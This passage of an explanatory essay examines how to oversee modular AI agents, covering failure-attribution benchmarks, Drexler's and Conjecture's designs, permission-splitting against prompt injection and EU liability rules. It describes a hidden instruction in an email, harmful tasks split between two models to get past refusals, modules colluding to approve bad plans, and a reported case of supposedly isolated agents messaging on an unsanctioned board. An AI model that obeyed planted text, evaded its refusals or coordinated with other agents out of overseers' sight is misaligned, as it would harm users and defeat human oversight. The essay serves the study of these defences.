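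But a message can also leave out the planner's uncertainty, the options it rejected and the source of its recommendation, because the planner writes it for another module. "Book the 08:45" looks the same whether the planner compared all the fares or followed an instruction hidden on the ticket seller's page. Training the planner to write messages that other modules accept could also make them more persuasive without making them more complete. A message is therefore good evidence of what information the receiving module had, but much weaker evidence of why the planner sent it.

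Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argued that a language model inside an agent would find it hard to secretly pursue its own goals. It would have no evidence that its outputs controlled an agent, and it would have to store any long-term plan in memory that people can read. The point about memory still partly holds. But current agents' prompts list the tools the model can use, which makes it obvious that its outputs lead to actions.

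### Finding the agent and the step

An ordinary program often stops with an error message when something goes wrong. An agent can make a bad decision, carry on and deliver a wrong result many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. Failure attribution means finding the decision that caused the failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. One is Magentic-One, and an algorithm assembled the others for particular tasks. Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed:

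decisive step = min {t : correcting step t turns failure into success}

If a booking agent searches for the wrong date at step 2 and buys a useless ticket at step 5, the decisive error is at step 2. The experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table averages results over both kinds of system, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original task.

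| Method | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |

GPT-4o could name the agent far more often than chance, but its best result for the step was barely better than guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy in naming the step. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 didn't do consistently better. But on Magentic-One's logs, the method of reading everything at once came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time, which could at least narrow a person's search.

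The scores were low partly because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 new failures with the full input to every step and a description of the system. An agent that could search these records identified the responsible agent 66% of the time and the responsible step 30% of the time. With only the outputs, its accuracy was 54% and 17%. These results favour designs with enforced interfaces, because a harness that controls what a module receives can also record it.

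Rerunning parts of the task to test possible explanations raised step accuracy slightly further, to 33%. All these figures are for cases where the investigator knew the correct answer to the task. When the investigator didn't know it, as is often true for a company in ordinary use, accuracy was about 28% with reruns and 26% without them. Early mistakes were also much harder to find. In Magentic-One, the methods identified only 8% of decisive errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third.

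Newer methods try to follow an error through the system. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) tries to distinguish steps that went wrong despite receiving valid input from those that passed on an earlier mistake. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the wrong result, look separately for agents stuck in loops, and pick up to four possible causes. A model then judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. This improved the best previous step accuracy on Who&When by 3.45 percentage points for Magentic-One and 4.40 for the automatically assembled systems. *ReplayRCA* (2026), published the same month, still describes the reported step accuracies on this test as low.

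The labels may be part of the problem. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the failed steps in 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks writing code is a reasonable start. When Yeonjun In and colleagues asked language models the same question several times, the varied answers matched different experts' views quite well. The researchers conclude that earlier tests made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. This is plausible but only partly good news for oversight, since a company that wants to know which module to fix may get several reasonable answers.

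Researchers can get more certain labels by causing failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers made by planting an error in a successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. They know which error they planted, but planted errors may differ from the ones agents make by themselves. Some of these failures still have more than one acceptable label, according to *DeFA* (2026).

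### A failure between modules

A failure in a modular system may not come from any single module. Suppose a user asks why carmakers ran out of chips in 2021, what they have changed since, and whether it could happen again. The lead agent tells three subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", an instruction from an early version of Anthropic's system. As happened there, one subagent looks into 2021 while the other two duplicate each other's work on 2025. Everything they report is accurate, but the final report leaves out what carmakers changed because no subagent looked into it.

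The lead agent had the user's full question and gave the subagents a reasonable one-sentence instruction. Each subagent did sensible research based on that sentence, but couldn't see the question or what the others were doing. The information that would have prevented the failure was in the system but got lost in the handover. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) classifies such problems by whether information is missing, degraded, buried or polluted. Here, it was missing from the subagents' contexts.

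Published rules for assigning blame give different answers for the same trace.

| Rule | Where it puts the blame |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: the earliest step whose correction would save the run | The lead agent's instruction |
| Chen and colleagues: the point where a module whose job was to catch the mistake missed it | The lead agent's final review, if its job included checking for gaps |
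| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*: a wrong output from valid input | The subagents, if the short instruction counts as valid |

Rerunning the task can show which changes would help. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times and measures how much the results change:

effect of a step = P(failure | original step) − P(failure | new version of the step)

Suppose the report is incomplete in 80 of 100 reruns with the original instruction, but in only 15 when the lead agent gives each subagent a separate part of the question. The new instruction lowers the rate of incomplete reports by 65 percentage points. Now suppose the original instruction stays, but the harness also gives every subagent the user's question and a list of the others' tasks, and the report is incomplete in 20 of 100 reruns. Both changes work, so the experiment doesn't show that the lead agent alone or the subagents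 alone were at fault. Which of them should have acted differently depends on the responsibilities the designer gave each.

Other failures need two corrections at once. In these cases, *DCFA* (2026) attributes the failure to the step whose correction helps most, while *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of changes that would repair the run. A set of possible repairs is probably more useful to a developer than the name of a single step. Anthropic's own repair changed the interface by making the lead agent's instructions more detailed.

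### Traces in production

Before Anthropic added full tracing to Claude's Research feature, users complained that agents missed obvious information, and the company couldn't tell why. The agents might have searched for the wrong words, chosen poor sources or used tools that failed. Traces let Anthropic tell these causes apart and fix them systematically. Engineers who watched agents work step by step in simulations also saw some keep searching after finding enough results. Anthropic doesn't say how many failures it traced successfully or how long this took.

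The company also found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change what the subagents did. This makes it harder to study the system one module at a time, as Parnas had hoped modularity would allow. Human testers found other problems by looking at the results. For example, they noticed that early agents tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers.

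Even a complete trace is useful only if somebody can get through it. If four subagents read 320,000 tokens between them, the trace runs to at least 240,000 words or so. A person reading 240 words a minute would need nearly 17 hours. Recording the full input to every step, as Chen and colleagues recommend, makes the problem worse because each input repeats much of the previous one. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs come to about 5 million tokens in total:

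1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000

Software can save space by storing only what is new at each step, but the reader still has to work out what each module could see. In practice, companies will need language models to read most traces, and those models still usually name the wrong step. Privacy also limits what people can read. Anthropic says it monitors patterns in agents' decisions and interactions without looking at the contents of individual conversations.

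Current methods may also be better at finding patterns across many runs than at explaining individual ones. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures, despite making many errors on individual runs. A developer can use that result to decide which module to improve first, but it doesn't explain why the agent refused a particular traveller's refund.

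## Whether limits on the parts limit the whole

A second argument that modular agents are easier to oversee rests on limiting what each module can do. Supporters argue that if every module has a narrow task, little information and few permissions, the whole system will stay within bounds even when nobody can explain what goes on inside the modules. These limits take effect earlier than a trace, which can explain a wrongly refused refund only after the customer has received the refusal.

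Limiting the modules works only if the limits hold in practice and modules that are harmless alone are also harmless together. It also depends on companies continuing to build and buy limited systems when less limited ones are on sale.

### Services, roles and budgets

Before language models became widespread, researchers who worried about advanced AI usually imagined a single agent that pursued its own goal and rewrote itself to become more capable. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different picture, comprehensive AI services, in which general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of services such as translation, design and programming. One service develops new services, so the collection can expand without any part rewriting itself.

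Eric Drexler expected neural networks to remain hard to understand, so he looked for ways to control them that don't depend on understanding their inner workings. Developers can restrict the information a model receives, compress the model into a smaller one with room for less knowledge, or return it to a saved state so that it retains nothing from the last job. They can also train specialist models on narrow material and combine them for complex tasks.

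He argued that strong optimisation makes a component safer, because a component tuned to do a bounded task efficiently has no computation to spare for anything else. This is true only if the measure of success penalises computation and side effects. If a developer scores a fare-finding module on ticket prices alone, training does not discourage it from flooding the seller's website with requests.

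In 2023 Drexler adapted the idea to language models in a design he called an open agency. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. He mentions travel planning as an everyday example. Several model calls might propose journeys from Leeds to London, others would look for problems, and the traveller would pick one journey. A booking module would then receive the chosen trains, a limit of £120 and a deadline. Most of the proposals would go unused, and no module would both choose the plan and carry it out.

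The two proposals limit different things. In 2019 Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but an open agency divides only the roles, and a very capable general model could fill any of them. *Role Architectures* explains why dividing the roles might still help. A public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types, while a model in a fixed role has to behave well only with that role's inputs and actions. The booking module doesn't have to handle a stranger's argument for buying a first-class ticket, provided that such text can't reach it.

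Critics object that dividing the work leaves the hard problem where it was. If no module is very intelligent, they argue, the system won't be able to do the most important tasks, and if one module is, that module is already dangerous. Drexler replies that his argument doesn't assume limited intelligence. It relies on making it difficult for modules to cooperate in deceiving people. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of the original report, lists conditions that would make such collusion difficult:

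- The modules differ in their abilities, knowledge and roles.
- Some compete to propose solutions, and others compete to find flaws in them.
- The critics have no memory of earlier rounds, so they can't build up an arrangement with the proposers.

Current products meet these conditions only by accident. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index relied on three families of models. Some products also keep memory between sessions. A planner and a critic that run on the same weights may also approve the same bad plan without colluding, as the two copies of GPT-4o-mini did with the olympiad problem.

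### Parts that reason like people

Conjecture, a London startup, wanted to limit the parts' abilities as well as their roles. Its *Cognitive Emulation*, from February 2023, proposed building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The parts could be neural networks or ordinary code, as long as they reasoned in steps that people understood.

Conjecture called computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic". Its developers would use as little Magic as possible and mark where it remained, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers label code that lacks the usual safety guarantees. As a test, the company suggested that replacing the people in any system with its emulations shouldn't drastically change how the system behaves.

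By July 2023 the proposal had become more like a product. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described libraries of "macros" that each automate a task a person could do. The system would use language models sparingly, and a person would be able to intervene. The company ruled out autonomous agents, swarms and end-to-end training. It accepted that the result would be less powerful than a superintelligent system, and said that limiting its power was the aim.

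The hope behind the proposal was that society already knows how to keep human-level workers safe, through laws, contracts and management. One reader replied that people can't even build companies whose leaders reliably behave well. Limiting what each macro can do also doesn't limit how many copies a customer may run. One macro that reads a contract as well as a lawyer does isn't alarming, but 10,000 copies of it could read more contracts in a day than any law firm.

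Conjecture withheld most technical details to avoid helping companies racing to build more powerful AI, so outsiders couldn't test whether the parts of its system reasoned as people do. The company admitted that much of human intuition is "Magic" too, and that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with a bounded system.

Brendon Wong groups these designs as safety-first cognitive architectures. He proposes separating the stages of pursuing a goal, such as planning, choosing and acting, as well as mental functions such as memory and reasoning. He would also divide each line of thought into steps that people or other models can check. He notes that AutoGPT, a popular agent of 2023, already kept its memory outside the language model but hardly separated planning from acting, because one loop did both. The same is true of the plain loop that booked the Leeds train.

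| Proposal | What limits a module | How capable a module may be |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | Its training, information and task | Far better than people at its task |
| Open agency | Its role, budget and schedule | As capable as developers can make it |
| Cognitive emulation | A way of reasoning that people understand | About as capable as a person |
| Safety-first architectures | Rules and stores outside the models | Depends on the design |

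None of these proposals included an experiment comparing a system with limits to one without them. The best evidence comes from a much narrower limit, one that restricts which tools each module may use.

### An email assistant with its permissions divided

Suppose the traveller has an assistant that reads their email, answers routine messages and forwards documents. A stranger sends a message containing an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a given address. A single agent that can read the message, open the statement and send email is able to carry out that instruction.

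Training can make a model obey such instructions less often, but an attacker can keep trying. If the model obeys one hidden instruction in 100, and each attempt is independent, 300 messages give the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A divided assistant takes away the opportunity:

1. A reading module receives the message but has no tools. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the kind of message, a date and an amount.
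2. The harness rejects anything that doesn't fit the form.
3. A sending module receives the form and the traveller's own instructions, but never the message itself.
4. The harness lets the sending module write only to people the traveller has named.

The reading module may still follow the hidden instruction, but the form has no field for an address or a request to forward a file. At worst, the attacker can get a false date or amount into the form, which could still be expensive if another module pays invoices from it. A free-text summary field would bring back much of the original danger, because the summary could repeat the instruction to the sending module.

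The assistant also becomes less useful. If a colleague asks whether the hotel has parking and wants the booking sent to Sam, the form may have no field for parking, and the harness will block the message to Sam. The traveller can no longer tell the assistant to do whatever an email asks, because the separation prevents this. Asking the traveller to approve each exception would help, but a person who approves 40 requests a day will probably stop reading them.

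*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in performance for a more flexible design called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails and documents. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before every action. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in areas such as email and banking, CaMeL solved 77% with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system solved 84%. For many uses, a loss of seven percentage points is small. The guarantees cover only actions, so a malicious email could still make a summary misleading.

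### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Now suppose the traveller's employer uses a similar system and forbids it to send private files to outsiders. A research module may read private files and save notes in a shared folder, but it can't send email. A correspondence module may read the shared folder and email anyone, but it can't open private files. The research module copies a colleague's salary into its notes, and the correspondence module attaches the notes to a message:

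private file → shared folder → outside address

Each module has stayed within its permissions, so an audit of either one would find nothing wrong. The harness could mark the salary as private and block any email containing it. But language models rewrite what they read, so code can't easily tell which sentences in the notes came from the private file. The cautious solution is to mark all the notes as private, but if the system does this every time, it may soon be unable to send most of the shared folder.

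Spending limits can fail in a similar way. If three refund modules may each pay up to £50 without approval, and one customer's complaint reaches all three, they can pay £150 between them. To enforce a limit of £50 per customer, the harness has to track the total paid to each customer across all modules.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A system with 30 permitted actions has 900 possible sequences of two actions and 27,000 of three, even without counting the different things each action could apply to. In Simon's nearly decomposable systems, too, weak interactions between parts hardly matter in the short run but can shape the whole in the long run.

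Drexler wrote in 2019 that combinations of stable components could behave badly in unexpected ways, and that services might together begin to act like an agent that nobody had designed. He thought developers could avoid this more easily than they could control a single agent that modified itself, because they could learn which arrangements cause trouble. This is plausible when an arrangement stays the same long enough to study.

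Many agents don't have a fixed structure. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentArcEval* that an agent may break down a goal, choose tools and assemble a new structure for every request, so an assessment of one structure may miss the risks of the next. After screening 1,080 search results on evaluating software designs and selecting 119 studies, they concluded that no existing method suited agents without changes. They think designers should concentrate on guardrails that apply whatever structure the agent chooses, such as caps on computing budgets, and should keep monitoring the system in use. They also applied their own method to a tax assistant called Luna. This example illustrates how the method works but doesn't show that it prevents accidents.

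Experiments have also shown that combinations of models can be more dangerous than the models alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) divided harmful tasks between two language models. A strong model that refused malicious requests did the difficult but innocent-looking steps, and a weaker model that refused less often did the rest. The pair produced hacking scripts and insecure code much more often than either model did alone. In these experiments a person or program chose the division deliberately, but an orchestrator that hands out small subtasks could hide a job's purpose from its subagents in the same way.

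*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can cooperate when people need them to compete or check each other. The last kind is the most awkward for a modular design, because a checker is useful only if it doesn't cooperate with the module it checks.

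Even agents that are meant to be kept separate may communicate with each other. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, about a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI had run in July. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

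### Whether customers will accept the limits

Separating permissions makes the email assistant somewhat less convenient, and a competitor can offer a more convenient product by leaving the limits out. The same pressure may apply to more powerful systems. A company whose agent needs fewer approvals can finish jobs sooner, and a person who only wants to make money might prefer an agent that will do so by any available means with little supervision. If enough buyers choose agents with fewer limits, the limited systems could be rarely used, even if they are safe.

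Drexler replied on economic grounds that customers pay for results, such as a spacecraft design or a translated contract, and that a collection of services can deliver these without a unified agent that has its own goals. Finding out what people want is part of providing a good service, so he didn't regard human guidance as a handicap. In basic AI research, where results don't directly affect the outside world, people wouldn't need to approve every step.

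Language models weakened part of this case. In his 2023 review, Drexler wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that companies would probably build them even though services made them less valuable. A single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, which undercut his claim that combining many abilities in one system would be unnecessarily complicated. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes Drexler's model of AI services as evidence that advanced AI needn't be an agent that seeks power, but allows that there may be pressures toward such agents.

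Wong was more optimistic, predicting that safety-first designs could match or exceed the performance of less safe ones. An external memory, for example, can store a fact exactly, while a neural network may recall it wrongly. Kim and colleagues got mixed results from dividing work, which gives less reason for confidence, and any performance lost to safety restrictions would add to any lost to coordination.

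Conjecture's history is the nearest thing to a commercial test. The company accepted that its approach would be slower and might lose some ability. A reader of *Cognitive Emulation* predicted in a comment that the plan would have an impact only if the company was extraordinarily successful, because other developers couldn't easily add parts of it to their own systems. Conjecture's founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, were still setting out plans in December 2024, in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024).

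Conjecture changed its product in 2025, under pressure from competitors and short of funding, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a collection of notes on his essays and interviews. In 2026 Leahy said that the company had ended. He is now US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He calls for an international ban on building such systems, which suggests he no longer expects a safer product to win by itself. But many startups fail, and nobody outside Conjecture could compare its technology with its rivals', so the company's end is weak evidence about whether cognitive emulation could work.

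Salesforce's addition of fixed rules to Agentforce suggests that buyers sometimes want limits. A bank that would have to repay stolen money has a good reason to choose a safe email assistant that completes 77% of tasks over an unsafe one that completes 84%. Buyers are likely to want limits less when someone else suffers the harm, and the law matters most in those cases.

### Who answers for an assembled system

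An employer might buy a hiring agent from a company that combined its own ranking module with one firm's language model and another's document reader. If the agent wrongly rejects good applicants, each supplier can say that its part worked as described. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) found that surveys of agents seldom examine accountability and human oversight together with technical design. These issues are hard to separate from technical design in a modular system, because the interfaces between modules are often also the boundaries between companies.

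The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system built with it. It also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The Act classes screening job applicants as a high-risk use.

| Company | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the language model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do |
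| Maker of the document reader | Supplier of a component | Agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs |
| Seller of the hiring agent | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs |

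The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet, while those on general-purpose models already do. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model.

This arrangement deals with combinations of parts better than separate rules for each part would. The seller of the hiring agent is responsible for the complete system, including what its modules do together, and can't meet that duty by showing that each part passed its own test. The employer becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties if it sells the agent under its own name, modifies it substantially, or gives a different system a new purpose that makes that system high-risk.

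But the written agreements depend on the provider knowing who its suppliers are. The kind of agent Lu and colleagues describe might find another company's tool during a job and use it once, with no contract between the two companies. The provider could allow only tools from an approved list, which would make the agent less flexible but keep somebody responsible for each part.

Many ordinary agents fall outside the high-risk category. The ticket seller's refund agent probably does, so the Act would require little beyond telling customers that they are dealing with an AI. The Act also does not settle who pays compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and will apply to products sold from December 2026. It lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost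 data. It does not cover a purely financial loss such as a refused refund, so the customer would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess the risks before they deploy an agent, and limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should decide who is responsible for what, inside the organisation and among its suppliers, and set points at which a person must approve an action. They should also test and monitor their agents, and give users the information and training to use the agents responsibly.

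For the email assistant, such an approval point might come before any message to a new address. The framework warns that people tend to trust an automated system too much once it has worked well for a while. A company that relies on approvals would therefore need to check whether its staff still notice bad requests, for example by occasionally inserting one as a test.
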